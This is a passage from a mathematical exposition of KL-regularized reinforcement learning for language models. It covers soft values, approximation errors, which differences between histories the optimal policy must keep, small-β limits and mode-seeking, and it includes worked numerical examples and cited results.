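The policy that considers only the immediate reward gets more reward, but its KL penalty increases by more than the reward does. None of the three produces two adjacent 1s, because the base model gives that pair probability zero.

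The last symbol is still enough for choosing the next one when the end of the response is far away. Near the end, the choice also depends on how many symbols remain. After a 0, the probability of a 1 is 0.731 with one symbol left, 0.594 with two and 0.688 with three. It continues to alternate above and below 0.653, and with twenty symbols left it is 0.653 to three decimal places.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove the general result. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. If the base model is a Markov chain and the reward is a sum over adjacent pairs of states, the tilted distribution is again a Markov chain, with transition probabilities that vary with position. Far from the end, they approach a fixed set of probabilities, provided that the chain can reach every state from every other and does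 not move in a fixed cycle. A state can be a window of several tokens, so the result also covers base models that look back a fixed distance. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here.)

In this example, adding 0.634 to the base model's logit for 1 at every step produces the long-response optimum. A logit is the score a network computes for a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The addition raises the probability of 1 from 0.5 to 0.653 after a 0, and leaves it at zero after a 1. Cohen and colleagues studied fixed adjustments of this kind because some developers can change a model only through an interface that accepts such adjustments. They show that a fixed adjustment is exact if the ideal correction is the sum of one part that depends only on the token and another that depends only on the history.

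For most rewards, the ideal correction does not split this way, but Cohen and colleagues bound the loss in reward from using a fixed correction anyway. For rewards between 0 and 1, their guarantee on the improvement in reward falls by ε√(T/8), where T is the number of tokens and ε measures the mismatch at each step. With ε = 0.01 and 800 tokens, the guarantee falls by 0.1, though the actual loss could be much smaller.

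### Why soft values can be hard to compute

In the last example, the soft values required only two numbers per position because the future depends only on the last symbol. Papagiannis and colleagues show that one backward pass also gives the exact values for a general language model, but the pass must compute a value for every possible history. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of twenty tokens.

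This sum can be infeasible to compute even when sampling from the base model takes little compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". It is easy to sample a text and check its last word, but computing the exact probability requires a sum over all texts with that ending. Roth (1993) proved that problems of this kind are intractable in general. Even for a rule this simple, the next-token formula requires such a probability after every candidate token.

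One can instead estimate a soft value by sampling continuations and averaging exp(r/β). This works well when rewarded continuations are common. But suppose that after some token, success has probability 0.001 and β = 0.1. The true average is 23, but 100 sampled continuations have a 90% chance of including no successes, in which case the estimate is 1. The policy would then make the token 23 times too unlikely relative to tokens with accurate values.

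Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always avoid this problem if it sees only the rewards of complete responses. They hide a small set of rewarded strings among random strings of 0s and 1s. Until the algorithm finds a rewarded string, it can't distinguish this reward from one that is zero everywhere. In the worst case, the number of rewards it must check grows in proportion to the largest factor by which π* multiplies any response's base probability. This factor can grow exponentially with response length.

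A common shortcut, best-of-n, draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the Markov setting, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the divergence per symbol between its output distribution and the tilted distribution goes to zero if n grows exponentially with length. The required exponent is the KL divergence of the optimum from the base model. In the no-two-1s example, this is 0.029 per symbol, so a response of 1,000 symbols would need about 3.6 trillion samples. Sampling from the exact next-token probabilities requires generating only one response.

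Another approach uses a simpler model for the forecast. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) does this for rules about which words a text must contain, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate the probability that the finished text will have an attribute such as being nontoxic. The language model still supplies the next-token probabilities. According to *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), this method can enforce any rule that a finite-state machine can check. But even if every text satisfies the rule, the texts may not appear in the right proportions, because their proportions also depend on how well the simpler model's forecasts match the language model's.

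### What errors in the values do

Small errors in the soft values can add up over a long response. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model chooses a, b and c with equal probability, but c must never appear. The optimal policy therefore chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the approximate exponentiated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise. A policy that uses these values chooses a with probability 0.524. In a response of 10,000 tokens, it produces about 5,240 a's, whereas the optimal policy would produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Almost every response would therefore look unusual under the optimal policy.

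The errors add up because the approximate values don't agree with one another. Exact soft values satisfy the backward formula, which computes V(h) from the values one token later. Approximate values that also satisfy it are the exact soft values for some other reward, and sampling with them gives the optimal policy for that reward. Intermediate errors then cancel, as in the product for a whole response. If no soft value is off by more than 0.001 and the response has 500 tokens, the bounds of Rohatgi and colleagues allow a loss in J of up to 1 for arbitrary errors, but only 0.002 for values that satisfy the formula.

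Unlike values predicted by a separate network, values computed from a policy's log-ratios to the base model are guaranteed to satisfy the backward formula. This guarantee is also why one can recover a reward from a policy.

An error that is small at every step can also remove the effect of the reward completely. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a base model that flips a fair coin T times, with the fraction of 1s as the reward and β = 1/T. The optimal policy produces a 1 with probability 0.731 each time. If the value function lags one token behind, it gives both candidates for the next token the same value, so the policy is the same as the base model. Its KL-regularized objective is then 0.50 instead of 0.62, regardless of the response's length.

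One remedy for errors in the intermediate values is to let the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. If a token was a mistake, a low value at the next position makes the sampler likely to back up. With exact rewards for finished responses, the method converges to π* even when every intermediate value is wrong by a constant factor. The time to produce a finished response grows roughly with the cube of its length.

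Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to write balanced brackets. They gave it an unusual opening, which it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time, and trained a value function on 10,000 of its attempts. Each method then produced 3,000 completions.

| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Next-token formula with learned values | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
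| Highest-valued of 32 sampled tokens at each step | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| Sampling with backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |

With exact values, the next-token formula would have been correct every time, so its 42% failure rate comes entirely from errors in the learned values. Taking the highest-valued token at each step removed most of the failures, but it also removed all variety among the correct answers, whereas π* would have kept those answers in the base model's proportions. Backtracking was about as accurate and kept the variety, but it took about 23 times as many steps as the next-token formula.

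A further test with twelve openings used exact rewards at the last position, so every completion was correct. The next-token formula still placed the opening brackets differently from π*. Backtracking came closer to π* on all twelve openings but matched it exactly on none.

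## Which differences between histories the optimal policy still needs

According to the next-token formula, the optimal policy depends on the history through the base model's probabilities and the soft values. The base model's causal states group together histories that it continues in the same way. The optimal policy must distinguish two of these groups at every β even if the reward doesn't depend on what separates them, such as the spelling used earlier in an essay. If the reward does depend on the difference, the optimal policy can treat the two groups alike, but only through a numerical coincidence at a single β.

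### Comparing two histories

Let f be a complete continuation of a history h, up to the end of the response. The base model gives it the probability P_ref(f|h), and the finished response earns the reward r(h,f). Dividing the optimal policy's probability for the whole response by its probability of reaching h gives

π*(f|h) = P_ref(f|h) exp( ( r(h,f) − V(h) ) / β ).

This formula depends on the history only through its causal state, which the base model's distribution over continuations defines, and its residual reward, which is r(h,f) as a function of f, up to a constant. The constant cancels because reward from the history itself adds the same amount to r(h,f) and V(h). Two histories with the same causal state and the same residual reward therefore have the same distribution over continuations under π*.

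For the converse, suppose that π* gives two histories h and h′ the same future. Both must then permit the same continuations, because a finite reward never turns a zero probability into a positive one or the reverse. For every permitted continuation, we can divide one formula by the other and take logarithms:

log[ P_ref(f|h) / P_ref(f|h′) ] + [ r(h,f) − r(h′,f) ] / β = [ V(h) − V(h′) ] / β.

The right-hand side does not contain f, so the left-hand side must be the same for every continuation.

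If the base model's log-ratio is the same for every continuation f, it must be zero, because both distributions sum to 1, so the histories share a causal state. The difference in reward must then be constant too, so they also share a residual reward. If the log-ratio instead differs between two continuations, the difference in reward, divided by β, must change by exactly the opposite amount between them. This can happen for at most one value of β, and for none if the difference in reward is constant.

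| Base model's continuations | Residual rewards | Same future under π*? |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | At every β |
| Same | Different | At no β |
| Different | Same | At no β |
| Different | Different | At one β at most |

With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs of histories, and so finitely many exceptional values of β. Without a maximum length, the exceptional values still form a countable set. At every other β, π* must distinguish all the base model's causal states, subdivided wherever histories in the same state have different residual rewards. The resulting classes are the causal states of the text that π* produces and, by the theorem of Shalizi and Crutchfield, that text's minimal sufficient statistic.

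The most robust differences between histories are differences in which continuations the base model allows. In the Even Process, 1s come only in blocks of even length, so after a 0 and an odd number of 1s the next symbol must be a 1, while after an even number it may also be a 0. No finite reward can make these histories interchangeable, so the optimal policy must still distinguish odd counts from even ones.

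When the reward checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a given continuation earns the same reward whatever the solution so far contains, until the answer appears. All such histories that begin with the same prompt therefore have the same residual reward. By the table, the optimal policy then needs exactly the distinctions between them that the base model needs, at every β. For example, if one solution calls the unknown n and another calls it k, the base model continues them differently, and so does π*, even though the choice of letter doesn't affect the reward.

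A reward can also require distinctions that the base model didn't need. In the language with no two adjacent 1s, suppose a response earns reward 1 if its number of 1s is even. Take a history that ends in 0, with two symbols still to come. The base model generates 1 next with probability 1/2, regardless of how many 1s came before. At β = 1, the optimal policy generates 1 with probability 0.350 if the count so far is even and 0.594 if it is odd, so it depends on both the last symbol and whether the count is even. The earlier reward of 1 for each 1 adds no such distinction, because a given continuation adds the same reward after every history.

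The exact version of this test is less informative for learned reward models. A network that scores whole responses will rarely give two histories the same residual reward, so by the table almost every history needs its own class. Most of these differences could be too small to matter. For such rewards, a more useful question is how much the policy would lose by treating two histories alike.

### Three pairs of histories

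Suppose the next word in the essay from the earlier example can be "colour", "color" or a wrong word. If the essay has used British spelling so far, the base model gives "colour" a probability of 0.6, "color" 0.2 and the wrong word 0.2. If it has used American spelling, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Either spelling earns a reward of 1, and the wrong word earns 0.

Suppose two prompts ask for the capital of Australia, and the second also mentions Sydney. The base model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.8 after the first prompt and 0.5 after the second. Otherwise it answers "Sydney". After both prompts, "Canberra" earns reward 1 and "Sydney" earns 0.

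Finally, suppose the base model's probability of opening its answer with a bullet point is 0.8 after one prompt and 0.5 after a second. The reward is 1 for opening with a bullet point after the second prompt and 0 otherwise.

| Probability of | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.72 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour" after British spelling | 0.600 | 0.687 | 0.706 | 0.750 |
| "colour" after American spelling | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.250 |
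| "Canberra" after the plain prompt | 0.800 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.99999 |
| "Canberra" after the prompt with Sydney | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.99995 |
| Bullet point, unrewarded | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Bullet point, rewarded | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.99995 |

The earlier spelling affects the optimal policy at every β. The difference it makes to the probability of "colour" grows from 0.40 under the base model to 0.50 at β = 0.1, because the probability lost by wrong words is split between "colour" and "color" in the base model's ratio, which is 3:1 after British spelling and 1:3 after American spelling.

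When asked for the capital of Australia, the base model gives "Canberra" odds of 4:1 over "Sydney" after the plain prompt and 1:1 after the other prompt. The reward multiplies both odds by the same number, so the difference in log-odds stays at log 4, or 1.386, for every β. Li and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the difference in log-odds between any two histories with the same expected rewards, for every pair of actions. Both probabilities of "Canberra" still approach 1 as β falls. At β = 0.1, the policy answers "Sydney" about once in 88,000 attempts after the plain prompt and once in 22,000 after the other.

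The policy still needs to distinguish the two prompts, but ignoring the difference would cost almost nothing. To measure this cost, suppose that both histories are equally common and that the policy has to treat them alike. Its best choice is the geometric mean of the two optimal policies, renormalized. By the identity for J(π*) − J(π), its average loss is

−β log Σ √( π*(a|h) π*(a|h′) ),

with the sum over the possible tokens a. Ignoring the earlier spelling costs 0.131 at β = 1 and 0.014 at β = 0.1. Ignoring the difference between the two prompts about Australia costs 0.032 at β = 1, but only 0.0000006 at β = 0.1. The distinction between equally rewarded tokens therefore keeps much more of its practical importance as β falls than the distinction between a rewarded and an unrewarded token.

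In the bullet-point example, the coincidence that the derivation allows occurs at β = 1/log 4, about 0.72. The log-odds of opening with a bullet point stay at log 4 after the 0.8 prompt, where bullet points are unrewarded, and are 1/β after the 0.5 prompt, where they are rewarded. At this β the two are equal, and the policy opens with a bullet point 80% of the time after both prompts. At a larger β, it does so more often after the 0.8 prompt, and at a smaller β, more often after the 0.5 prompt. Close to the coincidence, the policy still needs to distinguish the prompts, but the distinction has little effect. At β = 0.7, for example, the probability is 0.800 after the 0.8 prompt and 0.807 after the 0.5 prompt.

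### Rewards for likely and unlikely text

A published statement of the general argument is hard to find. The nearest appears to be in *Extreme Quantum Advantage for Rare-Event Sampling* (Aghamohammadi, Loomis and colleagues, 2017), which studies how much memory a generator needs to produce the rare sequences of a random process. The method starts from the process's ε-machine, which consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. It raises each probability to a power and then rescales the results so that they again describe a random process.

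The new generator has the same states and permitted transitions as the old one. Aghamohammadi and colleagues state that it is typically also an ε-machine, with exceptions at only finitely many powers. They give no proof and leave a fuller treatment to a later paper. Their β is the power, not the weight of a penalty.

This corresponds to a reward equal to the base model's log-probability. Tomihari and Sato derived the optimal policy for this reward, which is π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized. For responses of limited length, the argument above then gives a slightly stronger result with no exceptions, because raising two different distributions to the same positive power and renormalizing never makes them equal. The claim by Aghamohammadi and colleagues concerns sequences of unlimited length, and it supports the general result only for this kind of reward.

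If the reward is minus the base model's log-probability, which favors unlikely text, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref to the power 1 − 1/β. At β = 1 the power is zero, so every response with nonzero probability under the base model becomes equally likely. Histories with the same possible continuations are then interchangeable, and the only differences that still matter are in what can follow. The coincidence in the bullet-point example affected only one pair of prompts.

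An example in the paper shows how abrupt the change is. The process tosses one of two biased coins, which land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.2, and the result determines which coin it tosses next. The process has two causal states, one for each coin. The usual measure of the memory they require is the entropy of the states' frequencies.

As the power approaches zero, both coins become nearly fair, but the required memory approaches one bit because the generator still has to remember which coin comes next and uses both about equally often. At a power of exactly zero, the coins are identical and the required memory is zero. The number of causal states and their entropy therefore don't show when a distinction has almost disappeared, but the loss from treating two histories alike does, since it falls smoothly to zero.

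The same measure can also rise while the states stay the same, if the optimal policy visits them more evenly than the base model does. In the language with no two adjacent 1s, both policies distinguish histories that end in 1 from all others. A third of the base model's histories end in 1, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. With a reward of 1 for each 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy raises that share to 0.395 far from the end of the response, and the entropy rises to 0.968 bits.

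### When the decision is a single token

Li and colleagues work out which differences between histories the optimal policy still needs when the model makes one choice and its answer doesn't enter the later context. In their small hidden Markov worlds, the hidden state has a task variable and a nuisance variable. At a query, the model chooses one token and earns reward 1 if the token belongs to the class specified by the task variable. The model can't see that variable, so the expected reward depends on the belief state, but only through the probabilities of the task variable's values.

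Two beliefs can agree on those probabilities and still differ about the nuisance variable. Li and colleagues call the set of all such differences the reward-null kernel. If b is the vector of belief probabilities and Mb is the vector of expected rewards, the kernel consists of the vectors d with Md = 0 whose entries sum to zero. Adding such a vector to a belief changes no expected reward. In their main world, both variables have three values, which gives nine hidden states. A belief can therefore vary in eight independent directions, of which two affect the expected reward and six belong to the kernel.

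We can divide the kernel further by whether a difference between histories affects the distribution of the next token. Each token in this world includes a symbol, u or v, that depends on the nuisance variable. The first nuisance state emits u 95% of the time, the second emits v 95% of the time, and the third emits each half the time. Suppose that one history leaves the first two states equally likely, while another makes the third certain. The next symbol is u with probability 1/2 in both cases, so the difference between these histories does not affect the next token's distribution.

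A difference between histories can still affect later tokens, because nuisance states tend to persist from one token to the next. If the first two states were equally likely before a u appeared, the u makes the first state much more likely, and the probability of another u rises above 0.8, but if the third state was certain, that probability is still 1/2.

In this world, three of the kernel's six dimensions don't affect the base model's next-token probabilities. The other three, which Li and colleagues call the next-token-visible component, change those probabilities without changing the expected reward, as the earlier spelling does in the essay.

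The optimal policy for a single choice multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by the exponentiated expected rewards. It therefore depends on the belief only through the next-token probabilities and the probabilities of the task variable. When several tokens belong to the same class, the visible component matters at every β because it determines how the base model divides probability among equally rewarded tokens. The policy does not depend on the invisible component at any β.

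This agrees with the test for whole continuations, because the whole continuation here is one token. Li and colleagues list the restriction to one-step decisions as a limitation and leave longer tasks open. If the policy instead wrote a longer response using the hidden Markov process's symbols, it would need the invisible component, because that component changes the probabilities of the second and later symbols.

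In a longer response, two histories can differ in the optimal policy's next-token probabilities even if the base model's are the same. In the earlier example of a response that starts with A or B, the success rate was 10% after A and 90% after B. Suppose that a second history reverses these rates but leaves the base model's next-token probabilities unchanged. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.315 after the first history and 0.685 after the second.

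Li and colleagues also consider worlds in which each class has only one token. These worlds have no ties, as in the example about Australia, and the visible component matters less as β falls. Their theory predicts that exchanging nuisance information between histories with the same task probabilities changes the optimal policy by a total variation distance of 0.154 at β = 1, 0.070 at β = 0.3 and 0.008 at β = 0.04. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions.

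The result requires the base model's preferences to vary with the nuisance variable. If the actions are new tokens to which the base model always gives equal probabilities, the optimal policy is proportional to the exponentiated expected reward alone. The policy then needs no part of the reward-null kernel to choose an action, because the base model makes no distinctions for the KL penalty to preserve. A later section describes Li and colleagues' tests of these predictions on trained networks.

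### Updating a summary of the history

A summary of the history that is enough to make the current choice may not be enough to update the summary when the next observation arrives. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden bits, a task bit that determines the reward and a nuisance bit that does not. The model observes only their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

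Suppose one history shows that the nuisance bit is 0, another shows that it is 1, and neither gives any information about the task bit. Any answer about the task bit is then right half the time after either history, so the two have the same expected rewards, and a summary that records only the task bit's probabilities would merge them. Now both histories continue with the observation 0, which implies that the task bit equals the nuisance bit. The right answer is 0 after the first history and 1 after the second, but the merged summary doesn't record which history occurred.

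To avoid this, a summary must be closed under updating, meaning that the old summary and the new observation together determine the new summary. Li and colleagues define the coarsest such summary for expected reward, which merges two beliefs only if their expected rewards agree now and after every possible sequence of further observations. This summary may have to keep parts of the reward-null kernel even when the base model is uniform over the actions.

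How much the optimal policy keeps depends on the world. If the task and nuisance variables change independently and emit separate symbols, updating the task probabilities requires no information about the nuisance variable. Li and colleagues also built an entangled world, in which one part of each token depends on the sum of the two variables. In this world, they swapped the nuisance part of the belief between pairs of histories with the same task probabilities. After one further exact Bayesian update, the swap had changed the reward-relevant probabilities by 0.14 on average and the best answer in 17% of cases.

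A recurrent network has to keep this nuisance information in its state, because it updates that state one token at a time and cannot return to earlier tokens. A transformer can recompute the belief from the context when it has to choose, so it doesn't need to keep the information in a running summary as long as the relevant tokens are still in the context.

The classes defined by causal state and residual reward are always closed under updating. If two histories have the same distribution over whole continuations, they still do after the same next token. If the two histories' rewards differ by a constant over all continuations, they differ by the same constant over the continuations that begin with that token.

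*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar condition. The model-irrelevance abstraction merges two states only if they give the same observations and, for each action, the same probabilities of moving to each merged class. The requirement on these probabilities, like closure under updating, prevents merged states from requiring different treatment later.

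### What control needs without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, an agent needs only enough information to choose a best action. The standard model for control with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) gives the example of a physician who sees symptoms and test results but not the disease, and has to choose between waiting, testing and treating. The belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history, is enough to choose a best action, except in variants of the problem such as those with delayed observations. But a physician who would give the same treatment for two diseases, now and at every later stage, doesn't need to know their separate probabilities.

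*Informed POMDP* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2023) uses a less demanding definition, under which a summary is sufficient for optimal control if some policy that uses only the summary scores as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. Subramanian and colleagues (2022) had proved that a summary is sufficient if it can be updated recurrently and, for each action, predicts the reward and the next observation as well as the full history does. *Informed POMDP* generalizes this result to summaries that predict the reward and extra information, available only during training, about the hidden state. It leaves to future work the problem of ensuring that the summary is also necessary.

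With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is unique, and so is the minimal summary of the history. Without the penalty, there may be several optimal policies and no minimal summary. Suppose the best actions are a and b after one history, b and c after another, and a and c after a third. Any two of these histories can be merged because they share a best action, but all three cannot, because no action is best after all of them. There are three ways to merge a pair, and none of the resulting summaries can be computed from another, so there is no minimal summary.

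The difference is also clear when there is only one best action. Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, gives the example of deciding whether to put equipment outdoors. The payoff is 1 for putting it out in sunshine, −2 for putting it out in rain, −1 for keeping it in during sunshine and 0 for keeping it in during rain. If the probability of sunshine is p, putting the equipment out has expected payoff 3p − 2, and keeping it in has expected payoff −p. Putting it out is better whenever p is above 1/2, so someone choosing the best action doesn't need to distinguish a 60% chance of sunshine from a 90% chance.

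Brodu's decisional states group histories that have the same best decisions and the same best expected payoff. He shows that histories in the same causal state always share a decisional state, but not the other way round. A decision maker may therefore need far fewer classes than a forecaster.

With a KL penalty, the 60% and 90% forecasts require different action probabilities even if the base model chooses each action half the time in both cases. The advantage of putting the equipment out is 4p − 2, which is 0.4 for the first forecast and 1.6 for the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy puts it out with probability 0.599 after the first and 0.832 after the second. These probabilities differ because the penalized optimum depends on how much higher one action's value is, not just on which action has the higher value, as in unpenalized control.

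Reinforcement learning researchers classify ways of grouping states by which differences between the states they preserve. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compares two ways of grouping states to reduce the number of test cases. One groups states that have the same best action, while the other groups states only if every action has the same value in each of them. The paper favors the second because comparing only the best action is coarse. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places both on a longer scale, from grouping states by their full observable dynamics down to grouping them by their best action.

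*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the optimal policy in decision processes with random transitions. The formula contains the base model's probabilities as well as the soft action values. Two states with identical soft action values can therefore require different behaviour if the base model's action probabilities differ between them. In the spelling example, each word has the same value after the British and American spellings, but the base probabilities differ.

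The two theories agree once the base model's log-probability counts as part of the reward. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong et al., 2025) defines sufficiency relative to a chosen quantity, such as the expected future reward of any policy. A summary of the essay can leave out which spelling came earlier if that quantity includes only the reward r for accuracy, but must keep it if the quantity includes r + β log π_ref, the effective reward from the entropy form of the objective. Any summary that determines the expected effective reward of every policy also determines how π* continues the essay.

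## Lowering the penalty: small β, the limit, and no penalty at all

At almost every positive β, the optimal policy has to distinguish all the histories that the base model distinguishes. Lowering β doesn't remove this requirement, but it usually reduces how much a policy loses on the regularized objective by ignoring it. At β = 0 the requirement disappears. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as commonly used.

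### From the base model to its best responses

Let r_max be the highest reward among the responses that the base model can give. Subtracting it from every reward does not change π*, so π*(y) is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp( −( r_max − r(y) ) / β ).

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every response, so π* is close to the base model. Each probability changes by a factor of roughly 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the base model's average reward. In the ruby example r̄ is 0.6, so at β = 10 the probability of the answer with "colour" rises only from 0.400 to 0.416.

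As β approaches 0, the exponential stays at 1 for the responses with the highest reward and goes to 0 for all others. With finitely many responses, the limit is therefore the base model conditioned on the highest reward. For the ruby prompt, the limit gives probability 0.8 to the correct answer with "colour", 0.2 to the one with "color" and 0 to the two wrong answers. It keeps the base model's 4:1 ratio between the correct answers, but no information about how often the base model was wrong or which mistakes it made.

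Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies this limit when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. He proves that the limit is the policy closest to the base model among those that are always correct. Its divergence from the base model is −log A, where A is the base model's probability of being correct. If A is 10%, the divergence is 2.30, and the optimal policy never diverges more than that, however small β is.

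How small β must be for the optimum to be near its limit depends on A, because the optimal policy's odds of being correct are the base odds times exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that to be correct 90% of the time, the optimal policy needs β = 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is correct half the time. He recommends choosing a success rate and working out β from it. However, a single β can't produce the same success rate on prompts with different base rates. At β = 0.23, a prompt with a base success rate of 50% ends up at 99%, while one with a rate of 0.1% reaches only about 7%.

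The limit also exists when responses can be any length, provided that some response attains the highest reward. If each extra line of checking earned half of the remaining reward, no response would be best, and the optimal policy would shift towards longer and longer responses as β shrank, without converging.

### Setting β to zero

At β = 0, the objective is the average reward alone, so any policy that gives only best responses maximizes it, whatever their proportions. For the ruby prompt, a policy that always writes "colour", one that always writes "color" and one that mixes them 4:1 all score 1. The 4:1 mixture is the limit of the optimal policies as β approaches 0, but the objective at β = 0 doesn't favor it over the other two.

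For every β above 0, the 4:1 mixture scores higher than always writing "color". The difference is β log 5, or about 1.61β, which approaches 0 as β does. As Dymetman points out, one therefore has to compare the policies before taking the limit, because taking the limit first erases the difference.

Removing the penalty also removes the restriction to responses that the base model can give. If a response with base probability zero has the highest reward, it is optimal at β = 0 but has probability zero under π* at every β above 0. If the base model can give every response and exactly one has the highest reward, the limit as β approaches 0 is the same policy as the optimum at β = 0.

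A developer can train towards the limit directly by minimizing KL(limit || π), which amounts to log-loss training on the base model's own correct responses. Methods such as STaR and RAFT, which collect high-reward samples and train on them, approximate something similar, according to GX-Chen and colleagues. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π || limit), is useless as a loss because it is infinite for any policy with even a tiny chance of an incorrect response, and a language model nearly always has such a chance.

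### What the limit still has to remember

After a history h, the limiting policy continues as the base model would, conditioned on the best reward still available from h. It can treat two histories alike if these conditioned distributions are the same. The three pairs of histories from the previous section give three different results:

| Pair of histories | β above 0 | Limit as β → 0 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
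| British or American spelling so far | Must distinguish | Must distinguish | Need not |
| Two prompts about Australia's capital | Must distinguish | Need not | Need not |
| Bullet point rewarded after only one prompt | Must distinguish, except at β = 0.72 | Must distinguish | Need not |

Only "Canberra" earns the full reward after either prompt about Australia, so both limiting policies always answer "Canberra". When every history has a unique best continuation, the limiting policy depends only on which continuation that is, and no longer on the base model's probabilities. Histories with very different futures under the base model can therefore fall into one class.

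The essay has two correct continuations. The limiting policy writes "colour" 75% of the time after British spelling and 25% of the time after American spelling, so its choice still depends on the earlier spelling. At β = 0, a policy that writes "color" regardless of the earlier spelling is just as good. In the bullet-point example, every opening earns the same reward after the unrewarded prompt, so the limiting policy keeps the base model's 80% after that prompt. After the other prompt, it always uses a bullet point. Without a penalty, always using a bullet point is optimal after both prompts.

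Even when several continuations tie for the highest reward, the limiting policy can treat some different histories the same way. Suppose two writers have both used British spelling, but one is more careless. The base model gives "colour" 0.6, "color" 0.2 and a wrong word 0.2 after the careful writer's text, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 after the careless writer's. At β = 1, the optimal policy avoids the wrong word 92% of the time after the careful writer's text and 64% of the time after the careless writer's. In the limit, it always avoids the wrong word and keeps the same 3:1 ratio between the spellings for both writers, so it still depends on the writer's spelling but no longer on how careless the writer is.

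The limiting policy may also depend on the probabilities the base model assigns to events much later in the response. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, the limiting policy chose A a tenth of the time because the base model succeeded less often after A. At β = 0 either token is optimal, since a policy can be certain to succeed after either one.

### The cost of ignoring a base preference

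At β = 0.001, the optimal policy's probabilities in the essay are almost exactly those of the limit. A policy that writes each spelling half the time after British spelling, where π* has 75:25, falls short by β times its divergence from π*:

β [ 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) ] = 0.144β.

This is 0.00014 units of reward. One additional wrong word in about 7,000 attempts would reduce the average reward by the same amount. The exact optimum still contains the base model's preference, but a change that improved accuracy very slightly would raise the objective even if it destroyed that preference.

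A small β also weakens the gradient that would correct such an error. Suppose a model has one adjustable logit for each spelling and follows the exact gradient of the objective. Near 75:25, the gap between its log-odds and the optimal ones shrinks at a rate of 0.375β per unit of training time. Reducing β from 1 to 0.001 makes the correction a thousand times slower, so a run of ordinary length may end long before the model reaches the optimal odds.

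### Responses that almost tie

As the ruby example showed, small, accidental differences in reward matter more as β falls. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in favour of "color" multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and changes the 4:1 preference for "colour" to about 5,500:1 for "color". For a difference of 0.1, GX-Chen and colleagues calculate a factor of about 10⁴³.

Whether two responses count as tied therefore depends on β. If their rewards differ by much less than β, the optimal policy nearly keeps the base model's ratio between them. If they differ by much more, the response with the lower reward practically disappears. A β that removes wrong answers and keeps the base model's ratios among right ones has to lie between the accidental differences in reward and the meaningful ones. For example, if accidental differences are 0.01 and right and wrong answers differ by 1, β = 0.1 changes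 the ratio between two right answers by about 10% and divides the odds of a wrong answer by 22,000. If the accidental differences are as large as the meaningful ones, no β can do both.

Base probabilities and rewards can also pull in opposite directions. GX-Chen and colleagues built a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two groups of good ones. One group had reward 0.75 and a base log-probability of about −4.05 per token; the other had reward 1 and about −5.95. The tokens in the two groups are equally likely under π* when the advantage in reward, divided by β, equals the disadvantage in log-probability, which gives

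β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

In the simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. By the formula, a token from the common group is 1.3 times as likely as one from the better group at β = 0.15. At β = 0.10, the token from the better group is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. When β is much smaller than the crossover value, the common group no longer keeps a substantial share of the probability.

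### Two meanings of "mode-seeking"

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Researchers often call reverse KL mode-seeking and use this to explain why models lose variety in reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), for example, use the term while discussing why trained models often do better on a single attempt but worse over many attempts. The term can refer to two separate effects, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that only one of them comes from the direction of the divergence.

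That effect arises when a model is too simple for its target, for example when the target has two separate peaks and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Reverse KL heavily penalizes probability in the gap between the peaks, so the best bell curve covers only one of them. Forward KL, which has the target as its first argument, penalizes missing a peak, so the best bell curve is wide and covers both. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the fit with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks.

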